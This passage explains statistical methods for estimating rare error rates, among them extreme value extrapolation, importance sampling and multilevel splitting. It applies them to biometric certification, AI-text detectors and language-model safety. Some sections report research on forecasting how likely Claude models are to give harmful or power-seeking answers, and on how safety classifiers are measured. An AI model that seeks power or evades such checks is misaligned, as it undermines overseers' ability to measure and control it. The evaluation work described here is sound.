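Some buyers need an error rate so low that tests produce too few errors to measure it. A phone maker, for example, may want a face recogniser that accepts only one stranger in a million. According to ISO/IEC 5152, *Biometric performance estimation methodologies using statistical models* (2024), measuring that rate to within 30% takes 30 million comparisons and usually several thousand people. That many people are enough only if the tester compares everyone with everyone, which yields 30 million pairs from about 7,750 people.

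Testers who cannot collect enough errors to count can estimate the error rate by making an assumption. They may assume that scores become steadily rarer above the highest one observed, or that errors cluster where they know to look. Either assumption can be wrong, but testers can often check it at least partly against the data.

### Extrapolating from the highest scores

The false-alarm count is zero whenever no non-target score reaches the threshold, whether the highest score fell just short or far short. *Extreme value theory*, which engineers use to estimate the chance of record winds and tsunamis, takes that difference into account. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high enough cut-off approximately follow a *generalised Pareto distribution*.

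Suppose *k* of *N* non-target scores lie above a cut-off *u*. The estimated false-alarm rate at a higher threshold *t* is

(*k* ÷ *N*) × (1 + ξ(*t* − *u*) ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

The tester estimates the first factor by counting and the second with a model. The scale σ describes how large the excesses typically are, and the shape ξ describes how quickly larger excesses become rare. When ξ is zero, the second factor becomes e^(−(*t* − *u*)/σ). The rate falls more slowly than that if ξ is positive, and faster if ξ is negative. With a negative ξ, the rate also reaches zero at *u* − σ/ξ, so under the model no false alarms occur above that score.

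In the ISO/IEC standard's procedure, the tester fits ξ at many cut-offs and looks for a range over which it stays steady. A cut-off near the lower end of that range keeps the most scores. The tester then fits σ and ξ by maximum likelihood, compares the fitted distribution with the observed scores, and tries another cut-off if the fit is poor. The report must include the cut-off, both parameters and an upper 95% limit on the extrapolated rate. The standard also offers a variant that divides the scores into blocks and fits a related distribution to the few highest in each.

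The choice of cut-off can change the estimate greatly. In the running example, suppose the non-target scores follow a bell curve and the true false-alarm rate at the threshold of interest is one per million. The table shows the formula's estimates when σ and ξ match the exact mean and variance of the excesses, so there is no sampling error. In the third column, ξ is fixed at zero and σ matches only the mean.

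| Share of scores above the cut-off | Scores above it, out of 30,000 | Estimate per million, ξ fixed at 0 | Estimate per million, ξ fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,500 | 29 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 300 | 7.8 | 0.41 |
| 0.1% | 30 | 2.5 | 0.88 |

A low cut-off gives a badly wrong answer because the theory applies only to the far tail. A high cut-off reduces this bias but leaves few scores for the fit. The standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ) ÷ √*k*, or 0.17 with 30 scores. Moving ξ by one standard error either way, and adjusting σ to match, gives estimated error rates from zero to about six per million. With 300 scores, the range is about one per billion to three per million.

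Even so, these figures are well below the limit of 100 per million that the Rule of 3 gives after 30,000 trials without a false alarm. The extrapolation can narrow the range a lot if the tail has the assumed shape.

ISO/IEC's check on that shape is a *Q-Q plot*, which plots the quantiles of the observed scores against those of the fitted distribution. The points should lie close to a straight line. According to the standard, the top few points tend to stray from it because the highest scores vary so much by chance. Those points are also the nearest to the region of interest. For a stricter check, a tester can fit the tail to 3,000 randomly chosen scores and predict the false-alarm rate at a threshold where the other 27,000 give about 30 false alarms. If that prediction fails, the tester has little reason to trust a longer extrapolation from the full set.

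No check can reveal a group of trials that the sample does not contain. Suppose one pair of people in 100,000 are identical twins, and the recogniser accepts nearly all of them. The false-alarm rate then cannot fall much below ten per million at any useful threshold. But a test of 30,000 random pairs has a 74% chance of including no twins, in which case the fitted tail may fall smoothly to one per million. ISO/IEC's standard notes that relatives can add a small second peak to the scores and lets testers analyse such groups separately, but the data must include enough related pairs to do so.

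Mansfield and Wayman had rejected this approach in 2002, telling testers not to substitute a model for the histogram of observed scores. The new standard departs from their advice less than it seems to, because its final curve uses the observed scores below the cut-off and the model only above it. It also calls the result an "extrapolated false match rate", which helps buyers distinguish it from a measured rate. Mansfield and Wayman's rule remains better wherever there are enough errors to count. Where there are too few, a tester who follows it can offer only an upper bound, and a buyer may reasonably want the extrapolation as well.

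### Labelling more cases near the threshold

Sometimes a classifier has processed many cases, but labelling them all would be too expensive. Suppose it flags 500 of 1,000,000 cases, and reviewers label 2,000 drawn at random from the rest and find one miss. Each labelled case represents about 500 unflagged ones, so the estimated total is about 500 misses. The exact 90% interval for a count of one is 0.051 to 4.74, which scales to roughly 26 to 2,370 misses.

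If the reviewers also find that 400 of the flagged cases are targets, the estimated miss rate is 500 ÷ 900, or 56%. The interval runs from 6% to 86%, so the classifier could be missing few of the targets or most of them.

A random sample ignores the scores, although most misses probably lie just below the threshold. The tester can instead divide the unflagged cases into bands by score and label a larger share of the bands near the threshold. The estimate then adds up the bands:

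misses = Σ (cases in band ÷ labels in band) × misses found in band

Suppose reviewers label 500 of the 9,500 cases nearest the threshold and 1,500 of the other 990,000. They find 25 misses among the cases near the threshold and none among the rest. Each labelled case near the threshold represents 19 cases, so the estimate is 475 misses, with a 90% interval of about 330 to 660. The reviewers labelled no more cases than before, but the upper end of the interval is now twice the lower end instead of about 90 times.

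That narrow interval assumes that the far band contains hardly any misses. The labels alone do not establish this, because finding zero misses in 1,500 labels is consistent with up to about 1,980 misses in the band. Adding the upper limits for the two bands gives about 2,640, which is no better than the limit from the random sample. Without any assumption, the new design still raises the lower limit from 26 to about 330.

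To test the assumption, the tester can label several bands at successively lower scores. If the share of misses falls from 5% to 0.5% and then to 0.05%, the tester can reasonably expect few in the lowest band. The tester still needs to label a random sample from that band, because a classifier may give very low scores to targets of a kind it never learned to recognise. If reviewers found one such miss among the 1,500 far labels, it would represent 660 cases and more than double the estimate.

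### Importance sampling

A tester who can generate inputs can apply the same idea before running the model. *Importance sampling* draws inputs from a distribution where failures are more common than in ordinary use, then weights each failure to correct for this.

Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of input *x* in ordinary use, and let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the model fails on it and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is

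*p* = Σ *P*(*x*) × *f*(*x*)

Now choose another distribution *Q*, and multiply and divide each term by *Q*(*x*):

*p* = Σ *Q*(*x*) × (*P*(*x*) ÷ *Q*(*x*)) × *f*(*x*)

The error rate is the average of *f*(*x*) times the weight *P*(*x*) ÷ *Q*(*x*) over inputs drawn from *Q*, so the tester can draw *n* inputs from *Q*, add up the weights of the failures and divide by *n*. The estimate is unbiased as long as *Q* gives a nonzero probability to every input on which the model can fail. The best *Q* would contain only failures, in proportion to how often they occur in use, but constructing it would require already knowing the error rate.

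An unbiased estimate can still be badly misleading. Suppose a model fails on 5% of requests that contain an unusual date format and on 0.01% of all other requests. The unusual format appears in 0.1% of requests, so the model's true failure rate is 0.015%. A tester who knows about the date failures but not the others draws 10,000 requests, 99% of them with the unusual format.

The test should produce about 495 failures on dates, each with a weight of about 0.001. In 99% of tests, the 100 or so other requests will contain no failure, and the estimate will be about 0.005%, a third of the true rate. Its 90% band will nevertheless appear to be only ±7%. In the remaining 1% of tests, a failure on an ordinary request has a weight of 99.9 and raises the estimate to about 1%, which is 67 times the true rate. The estimate is correct only as an average over all tests.

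A raw count of 495 errors easily satisfies the Rule of 30, so the rule gives no protection here. The effective error count, calculated with each failure's weight in place of each person's errors, also stays at 495 until an ordinary request fails, then drops to about one. A low effective count is a reliable warning, but a high one does not prove that the test has covered the important inputs.

One partial remedy is to draw some of the inputs from *P* itself. If a share λ of them comes from *P*, no weight can exceed 1 ÷ λ. If half the 10,000 requests come from ordinary use, the limit is 2, so a single unexpected failure can no longer multiply the estimate by 200. But those 5,000 requests would contain an average of only 0.5 ordinary failures, so most tests would still miss this part of the failure rate. The tester should report a separate upper bound for it.

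In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the method to test three language models on school mathematics problems. They turned each problem into a template with changeable names and numbers, giving about 100,000 versions. Failures clustered on certain values. In one template, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, occurred when one fraction was 2/7. A repeated search raised the probability of such values in *Q*. Between 10% and 50% of the final sample came from the original distribution.

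For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, importance sampling needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling to reach the same precision on one template, but almost as many on another. The largest reductions came when a failure meant that most of the answers sampled for a problem were wrong, because voting removes scattered mistakes and leaves the systematic ones. The failure rates in those cases don't measure how often a single answer is wrong.

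Kim and colleagues checked their 99% intervals on 100 sample sets for each test size, and reported savings only where 98% to 100% of the intervals contained the true rate. They could do this because they had stored answers to every version of each problem. A tester who does not know the true rate cannot identify and discard the settings with poor coverage. The tester can still run the method on a more common kind of failure, where ordinary sampling gives 30 errors, and see whether the two estimates agree.

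### Multilevel splitting

Importance sampling needs a good *Q* from the start. *Multilevel splitting* approaches the failures in stages, using a score that rises as a case gets closer to failing. If the levels *L*₁, *L*₂, …, *L*ₘ rise to the failure threshold, the failure rate is a product:

P(score ≥ *L*₁) × P(score ≥ *L*₂ | score ≥ *L*₁) × … × P(score ≥ *L*ₘ | score ≥ *L*ₘ₋₁)

A rate of one in a million can be written as the product of six factors of 10%. The tester draws 1,000 inputs, keeps the 100 with the highest scores, and makes varied copies of them that still score above the lowest of those 100. The 100 highest-scoring of these start the next stage, and so on.

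If every stage worked like an independent sample, the relative standard deviation of the estimate would be √(6 × 0.9 ÷ 100), or 23%, from about 6,000 inputs. Ordinary sampling would need about 19 million inputs for that precision. But copies resemble their ancestors, as a speaker's recordings resemble each other, so the true precision is lower. If all 100 survivors of the fourth stage descend from two original inputs, the later stages cover only two families of failures.

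The score also has to guide the search to all the important failures. If some failures develop from inputs with low early scores, the first stage discards most of those inputs, and most runs will underestimate the error rate. The simplest check is to repeat the whole procedure with new random inputs. Widely scattered results are a clear sign that the estimate is unreliable, but close agreement may only mean that every run missed the same failures.

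*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that splits texts while a model is still generating them. The method starts many texts with equal weights and pauses at set points to sort the unfinished texts into groups. Each group gets about the same number of copies, so the method samples promising but improbable groups more heavily. The copies in a group share its total weight *W* equally.

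This introduces no bias. If each of a group's *n* places goes to text *i* with probability *wᵢ* ÷ *W*, text *i* gets *n* × *wᵢ* ÷ *W* copies on average. Each copy has weight *W* ÷ *n*, so their expected total weight is *wᵢ*, the same as the text had before. Even badly chosen groups add no bias, though the choice of groups affects the spread of the estimates.

The main test used a small model that writes children's stories, with a classifier to detect toxic ones. Liu and colleagues ran each version 40 times, with a budget of 14,336 samples per run. A version that grouped unfinished stories first by the model's internal activations and later by toxicity score was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping by toxicity score throughout was less than half as efficient as direct sampling, probably because the first words of a story are weak evidence of how it will end.

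Random grouping showed most clearly that diagnostics can be misleading. It had by far the highest effective sample size, 4,085 compared with about 750 for the others, yet about 91% of its estimates were zero.

The paper reports errors of 1% to 4% for its best versions, but these are errors in the average of 40 runs. Even for the most efficient version, single estimates had a standard deviation about one and a half times the true rate. The "true" rate of 1.24 in 100,000 is also uncertain, because it comes from only 13 toxic stories in 1,048,576 direct samples. The exact 90% interval runs from 41% below that rate to 59% above it, so an error as small as 1% is mostly luck.

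Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use splitting on models whose internals they cannot see. They turn random numbers into prompts with the help of a second model's vocabulary, then search in stages for prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive answers. If each completed stage keeps a share *p*₀ of the prompts, and *n* of the *N* prompts in the last stage reach the target after *m* − 1 completed stages, the estimate is

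*p*₀^(*m* − 1) × *n* ÷ *N*

Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models and two commercial ones, in some cases with as few as 200 evaluations. The estimates changed substantially with the source of the prompts, so they warn against treating the estimates as rates in actual use, where people write the prompts. The estimates are more useful for comparing models on the same artificial prompts.

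### Rare outputs of language models

An early study of this problem in language models, Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), compared estimates with rates measured directly. It used three small models and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words. For each combination, Wu and Hilton chose 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model ranked first for between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured these rates with 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, and then gave each estimation method only 2¹⁶, or 65,536, model runs.

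Two of the methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that lead to the target token. The other two extrapolated from the model's internal activations. *Quadratic logit decomposition*, the better of these, splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, so *n* activations give *n*² artificial ones. The extra samples are useful only if the two parts are independent, which being uncorrelated does not guarantee.

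Importance sampling did best, followed by the decomposition. A simpler extrapolation based on a bell curve barely improved on giving every token the same constant estimate. Wu and Hilton still see a need for methods that do not search for failures. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

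They scored an estimate *q* of a true rate *p* with the loss

*p* ÷ *q* − ln(*p* ÷ *q*) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of only 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so each method's results were first adjusted with a formula fitted to the known true rates. Cross-validation ensured that a token's own true rate wasn't used to adjust its estimate, but a tester with a new model would have no true rates to fit the formula to.

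*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same benchmark with a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero, and added a splitting method that works on activations. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens. The decomposition avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. The splitting method's estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered.

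With about equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, splitting did best on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. With a much larger penalty for underestimates, the decomposition did best because it tended to overestimate. Splitting also had a weakness, its reliance on a fitted distribution of activations, and Parulekar and Liu attribute some of its worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tail.

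The lowest of the benchmark's reference rates are also based on too few errors. A token with a rate of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs. A sample of that size meets the Rule of 30 only for rates above about seven in a billion.

### Forecasting from small tests

A developer may care less about the average failure rate than about the worst request among the millions that users will send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast that worst case from a small test. They measure the probability that the model's answer to each query shows a certain behaviour, which is informative even when no sampled answer shows it.

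They convert each probability *p* to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), and assume that, for high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly with that score. This is the generalised Pareto tail with ξ fixed at zero. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

For example, suppose the top 1% of queries have probabilities of at least 0.06% (a score of −2), and the top 0.1% have probabilities of at least 1.1% (a score of −1.5). Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then adds 0.5 to the highest expected score. The worst query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 7%, and the worst in 100,000 about 19%.

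The largest experiment tested how likely four Claude models were to give specified harmful answers. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of such an answer among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The tail method's forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, and were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250, and was too low 72% of the time.

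The tail method was within a factor of ten of the truth in 72% of cases. Since its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. A developer who relies on a single forecast has more than a one-in-four chance of a very large error, although most of these errors involve probabilities that were tiny anyway.

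The forecasts were better in a second experiment, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-choice questions under many system prompts (standing instructions that set the model's role). One answer in each pair showed a trait such as seeking power. The forecasts' average error in the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. In the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the small test had made the bad answer more likely than not, the errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18 respectively.

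A large deployment can be unsafe even if its riskiest query has a low chance of a bad answer. If users send a million queries and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk from tests of 1,000 queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

They acknowledge that fitting the line to ten scores makes it sensitive to the particular queries in the test. A tester can gauge this sensitivity by refitting the line on random halves of the data and comparing the forecasts. The later query sets in the experiments were at most a thousand times larger than the test sets. They also came from the same source as the test queries, so the results provide little evidence about users whose queries differ from those in the test.

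*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) forecasts the chance that at least one of *n* new queries has a risk above a limit τ. If a share *F*(τ) of queries is at or below the limit and the queries are independent, that chance is

1 − *F*(τ)^*n*

The paper used 30% of 7,725 queries to estimate *F* and found that the forecasts matched the other 70% well. But the queries consisted of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals. A random split puts paraphrases of almost every original on both sides, so the result shows that the method can forecast for new wordings of the same requests. Holding out every paraphrase of some originals would test it on new requests.

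*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) instead uses conversations from earlier deployments, with identifying details removed. The new model writes the next reply in each conversation, and auditors count the bad replies. The developer can state the expected rate before release, then test this forecast directly against the rate users encounter. The method is harder to apply when the model uses tools, because the tester may have to reconstruct the files or websites that the tools would have changed.

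This method still relies on counting, and Eshra and colleagues point out that it loses resolution when behaviours are rare enough. For a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 replies, the Rule of 30 requires three million simulated replies. A developer who can generate only 100,000 could count the more common behaviours and use one of the indirect methods for the rest. Both approaches can use the same past conversations as inputs, which at least removes the doubt about artificial prompts.

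## Checking a reported error rate

Someone who reads an error rate in a certificate, a model card or a research paper usually cannot rerun the test, but can ask five questions about it:

1. How many errors did the testers count?
2. How many trials did they run, and what counted as a trial?
3. How many independent people, websites or prompts supplied the trials?
4. When did the testers fix the threshold?
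5. How closely did the test data resemble the cases the classifier will meet in use?

A reader can compute an interval from the first two answers and use the other three to judge how far to trust it. Three claims from 2025 and 2026 differ widely in how many of these questions a reader can answer.

### A biometric reader that accepts one stranger in 10,000

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in without passwords, certifies fingerprint readers, face recognisers and similar components. It sets limits on their *false accept rate*, the biometric term for the false-alarm rate. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) defines four certification levels, which differ greatly in the size of the laboratory test.

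| Levels | People tested | Limit on false accepts in the laboratory | Pairs of people | 95% upper bound if no pair produces an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLevel 1 and 2 | 25 | 1% | 300 | 1.0% |
| BioLevel 1+ and 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 29,890 | 0.010% |

At the two "plus" levels, a product passes if the upper end of a one-sided 80% interval for its false accept rate is below 0.01%. FIDO simulated a test in which each of 245 people makes five verification transactions, and the laboratory compares each transaction with the stored records of the other 244, for a total of 245 × 244 × 5 = 298,900 comparisons. In that simulation, a product could make up to 23 false accepts and still pass.

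Twenty-three errors in 298,900 comparisons is a rate of 0.0077%. If the comparisons were independent, the exact upper bound on the true rate would be 0.0094% at 80% confidence and 0.0109% at 95%. A product that barely passes, with 23 errors, therefore supports the claim of 1 in 10,000 at 80% confidence but not at 95%, for which the limit in FIDO's simulation was 17 errors. Under the same assumption, a product whose true rate is exactly 0.01% would pass about 12% of the time, and one whose true rate is 0.005% would pass 98% of the time.

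However, the comparisons are not independent, because they involve only 29,890 pairs of people, each compared ten times. Just two pairs of lookalikes could account for 20 of the 23 permitted errors. For fingerprints, the 245 "people" may be fingers from as few as 123 volunteers.

ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2019), a specification for testing mobile devices, lists 300,000 comparisons from 776 people as the Rule of 30's requirement for a false accept rate of 0.01%. This count includes every pair of people, which the specification accepts as a reasonable approximation to independent trials. FIDO reaches almost the same number of comparisons with less than a third of the people by using several transactions from each. A system at the 0.01% limit would therefore be expected to make about 30 errors in FIDO's test, but those errors would carry less information than 30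 errors from 776 people.

FIDO's laboratories compute the interval with a bootstrap that resamples people, stored records and transactions. This method resembles the two-level bootstrap whose intervals Fogliato and colleagues found too narrow for false alarms. FIDO's simulation does not show whether FIDO's version does better, because it spread errors randomly across the comparisons instead of concentrating them on a few people.

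The vendor sets the threshold, and the laboratory keeps it fixed throughout the test. The same threshold must also satisfy the limit on false rejections, so a vendor cannot pass one part of the test with a strict setting and the other with a lenient one.

A vendor may also claim a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000 for a product at BioLevel 1 or 2, but the evidence for that figure is the vendor's own. The laboratory tests 25 people against a limit of 1% and then checks that its result is consistent with the vendor's claim. With ten transactions from each person, it would have 6,000 comparisons. A single false accept would give a rate of 0.017%, above the claimed 0.01%, so only a test with no false accepts would be consistent with the claim. Even if the comparisons were independent, a product with a true rate of 0.02%, twice the claimed rate, would have a 30% chance of producing no false accepts.

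One paragraph of FIDO's requirements contradicts the table about which limit applies to which level. A buyer should therefore ask how many people the laboratory tested, rather than rely on the name of the certificate. A test of 25 people cannot support a rate of 1 in 10,000.

The certified rate also applies only to strangers who present their own face or finger and make no effort to deceive the device. FIDO advises laboratories to leave identical twins out of the test. Separate tests cover photographs, masks and other fakes. A product can pass these tests while accepting up to 15% of attempts with each type of fake at BioLevels 1 and 1+, or up to 7% at BioLevels 2 and 2+.

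A reported error rate also depends on what counts as a trial. FIDO counts transactions, which may each include several attempts, and a device may allow five transactions before it asks for a PIN. A stranger who uses all five could have up to a 0.05% chance of getting in. A certificate at a "plus" level therefore supports a claim, with 80% confidence, about one transaction by an honest stranger. The laboratory has to document the rate it measured, so a buyer who wants to know more than whether the device passed can ask for the error count.

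### A text detector that wrongly flags one document in 24,000

Pangram Labs sells a detector for AI-generated text. A false positive is a human-written text that the detector labels as AI, and it can lead to a false accusation of cheating. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the model card for one version of the detector, lists false-positive rates for twelve sets of human-written text, with the number of texts in each.

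Multiplying the rate by the number of texts gives only an approximate error count, because the card rounds rates to the nearest 0.01%. For English academic writing, the card reports a rate of 0.02% on 62,971 texts, which comes to 12.6 errors, but any count from 10 to 15 would round to the same rate. Where several counts are possible, the table below uses the smallest to calculate the lower end of the interval and the largest to calculate the upper end.

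| Human texts | Number | Published rate | Errors recovered | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How-to articles | 166,194 | 0.04% | 59 to 74 | 0.027% to 0.056% |
| News | 100,199 | 0.03% | 26 to 35 | 0.017% to 0.049% |
| Academic writing, English | 62,971 | 0.02% | 10 to 15 | 0.008% to 0.039% |
| Poetry | 12,769 | 0.49% | 62 or 63 | 0.37% to 0.63% |
| Amazon reviews | 10,425 | 0.01% | 1 | 0.0002% to 0.053% |
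| Speeches | 1,058 | 0.00% | 0 | 0% to 0.35% |
| Academic writing, machine-translated | 600 | 0.17% | 1 | 0.004% to 0.93% |

Only the how-to articles and the poems certainly produced at least 30 errors. The speeches have the lowest error rate in the table, but the evidence for it is almost the weakest, since their true rate could be ten times that of news. The error rate for poetry is clearly higher than for ordinary prose, and chance can't plausibly explain the difference.

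The twelve sets together contain between 169 and 205 errors in 473,826 texts, or roughly one in 2,300 to 2,800. Pangram's undated company page *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives an overall rate of about 1 in 10,000. The page may describe another version of the detector, but the mix of texts alone could account for much of the gap. Dropping the poems and how-to articles from the model card's sets would leave between 48 and 68 errors in 294,863 texts, or one in about 4,300 to 6,100, so an overall rate has no clear meaning without a list of the texts tested.

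The card doesn't state how many authors, websites or publications the texts came from, so a reader cannot tell how much the errors cluster. The detector's score has four ranges, including one for lightly AI-assisted text and one for moderately AI-assisted text, and the card doesn't specify whether a human text in either of these counts as a false positive. Some of the test sets may also come from the same sources as the training data, because Pangram tests on both those sources and others, and the card doesn't identify which sets are which.

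The company released Pangram 4 in July 2026. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* reports a false-positive rate of 0.0041%, or one in 24,000, and 14 times fewer false positives than the previous version. *Pangram 4 review* (Kharisma, 2026), from a company that uses the detector, reports that the test contained one million English web texts and that the published 95% interval is 0.0032% to 0.0050%.

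A rate of 0.0041% on a million texts means 41 errors, which is enough for the Rule of 30. But the exact 95% interval for 41 errors is 0.0029% to 0.0056%, which is 1.5 times as wide as the published one. The published interval would be correct for about 80 errors in two million texts, or for a confidence level of about 84% with one million. Either the review has the number of texts wrong or the company's interval is too narrow. This hardly changes the conclusion, because both intervals are well below one error in 10,000 for texts like these.

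Kharisma also calculates that an outside tester would need about 73,000 human texts to confirm the claim. This figure comes from the Rule of 3, so the detector must make no errors on those texts. A detector with exactly the claimed error rate would make three errors on average in 73,000 texts and would have only a 5% chance of making none. Estimating the rate to within 30% would take about 730,000 texts.

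Smaller tests can still show whether the claim is badly wrong. The research group Epoch AI tested an earlier version, Pangram 3.3.2, and, by Kharisma's account, found no false positives in 495 passages by 99 authors. The Rule of 3 gives an upper bound on the false positive rate of 0.6% if the passages are independent, and 3% if passages by the same author always get the same result.

The best outside evidence on Pangram 4 comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). Visokay, Pan and colleagues ran the detector on 20,100 web pages collected between 2019 and 2021, before AI writing was common, and it flagged two. At the advertised rate, the expected number is 0.8, and two or more would occur about 20% of the time, so the result is consistent with the claim. But the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from 0.0012% to 0.036%, and the upper end is nearly nine times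 the advertised rate.

### The same detector on different pages

Visokay and colleagues also show how much the choice of data can affect an error rate. For their main analysis they used a free detector from Pangram, with the threshold set to flag 1% of human texts in a standard benchmark. On the early web pages it flagged 4.5% of those in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. The English group had about 1.8 million pages, so chance had almost no effect on these figures. They were higher than 1% because the benchmark texts were unlike the web pages.

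The false positives clustered by website, so Visokay and colleagues suggest that page templates set off the detector more than the writing did. A test on 1,000 pages from each of ten websites could therefore produce plenty of errors and still give a very misleading rate. For the same reason, Pangram's figure for long English prose is weak evidence of its error rate on product descriptions or lists of instructions. According to the Pangram 3.3 card, lists, manuals and templated writing produce more false positives.

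A user can get more relevant evidence by running the detector on old documents of the kind it will be used on. Isley, Gaebler and Goel did this in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), using applications to a master's programme in public policy. In the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect, the detector GPTZero marked virtually no essays as AI-written. Isley and colleagues counted only high-confidence verdicts that a text was mainly AI-written, and left out essays the detector labelled "mixed". A university that acts on "mixed" verdicts would need to count them separately.

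### A safety filter that refuses 0.05% of requests

Anthropic runs classifiers that block attempts to get dangerous information, such as instructions for chemical weapons, from its Claude models. Blocking an innocent request is a false alarm, usually called a false refusal. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report a refusal rate of 0.05% for their latest system on ordinary user traffic. They measured it from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, in which the system judged real requests without acting on them.

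The main text doesn't give the number of requests, so a reader can't work out the error count or compute an interval. A month of traffic to a popular model probably contained more than the 60,000 requests that would produce 30 refusals. A million requests would produce 500 refusals, and if the requests were independent, the 95% interval would extend only about 9% of the estimated rate either way. But they may not be independent, because one user may send dozens of similar requests, and the main text doesn't give the number of users either.

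A larger gap is that the main text reports no labels for the requests. The 0.05% is the share of all requests that the system refused, including any it was right to refuse. False refusals cannot outnumber refusals, so if nearly all the requests were innocent, the false-refusal rate was at most about 0.05% in that month's traffic. The actual rate could be far lower if many of the refused requests were real attempts to get dangerous information.

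Reviewers would need to label a random sample of the refusals to turn the ceiling into an estimate. If 40 of 100 sampled refusals were correct, the false-refusal rate would be about 0.03%. Labelling refusals takes much less work than labelling ordinary requests, since only about 100 of every 200,000 requests are refused.

For three earlier systems, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, these systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073%. The rate can therefore fall between test data and actual use, as it did here, or rise severalfold, as it did for the free text detector. The main text does not explain how they chose the threshold for the latest system, so it is unclear whether they had seen any of the December traffic beforehand.

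The latest system refuses a larger share of requests than its two immediate predecessors, 0.050% compared with 0.038% and 0.036%. Readers can't tell whether these differences are real without the number of requests, which is missing. If each system were tested on a separate sample of independent requests, the difference between 0.050% and 0.036% would be significant at the 5% level with about 170,000 requests per system, while the difference between 0.038% and 0.036% would require about seven million per system.

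Anthropic's earlier claim about the first version of its classifiers has a similar weakness. It reported that the refusal rate on user traffic was not statistically significantly higher with the classifiers. Almost any increase is insignificant if the sample is small enough, so the claim is informative only with a confidence interval for the increase.

An error rate averaged over all traffic can also be much lower than the rate for the people most affected. Suppose 1% of requests concern biology or chemistry and all the false refusals are among them. An overall rate of 0.05% would then mean a rate of 5% for those requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that one component of the system, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers they compared it with. A university laboratory deciding whether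 to use the model would want the rate for scientific requests, which can't be worked out from the paper's headline figure.

### The limit set by wrong labels

All these error counts depend on the labels being right. When a classifier is very accurate, even a few wrong labels can outnumber its real errors.

In the running example, the detector is expected to raise 30 false alarms on 30,000 non-target trials. If 0.05% of those trials, or 15, are mislabelled targets, a good detector accepts nearly all of them. The false alarm count then rises to about 45 and the measured rate to 0.15%. The exact 95% interval is 0.109% to 0.201%, which excludes the true rate of 0.1%.

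If *m* is the share of non-target trials that are really targets, then

measured false-alarm rate = (1 − *m*) × true false-alarm rate + *m* × share of targets accepted

For a good detector the last term is close to *m*, so the measured rate cannot fall much below the share of wrong labels, as Brümmer warned. With 300,000 trials and the same share of wrong labels, the tester would count about 450 false alarms. The interval would narrow to 0.136–0.165%, but its lower end would be further from the true rate than before.

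Labeling errors also inflate the miss count. If 15 of the 3,000 trials labeled as targets contain no target, a good detector rejects them, and the tester counts about 45 misses instead of 30.

Pangram 4's claimed rate would be very sensitive to mislabelled texts. If 41 of the million texts labelled as human were really AI-written, they could account for every false positive. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, so unfiltered recent pages could not have produced a rate as low as 0.0041%. The million texts must be old or carefully filtered. Old texts would be better, because filtering with another detector might also remove the human texts that detectors are most likely to misclassify.

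Visokay and colleagues treated every web page from before 2022 as human-written, but programs such as GPT-2 had already written some web text, so some of these labels may have been wrong. The free detector flagged 1,593 of the 20,100 pages in their sample as AI-written. If many of those had been AI-written, Pangram 4 should have flagged them too, but it flagged none. It flagged only two pages in the sample, both of which the free detector had passed.

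This audit is good evidence that the labels were mostly right, but a check by people who know who wrote the pages would be stronger. Both detectors come from the same company, and they tend to miss the same texts among those known to be AI-written. An AI-written page that both labeled human would have passed the audit. The team that found duplicate identity numbers in NIST's 2008 speaker recognition data had an advantage because they could listen to the recordings.

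### Why rechecking only the errors is biased

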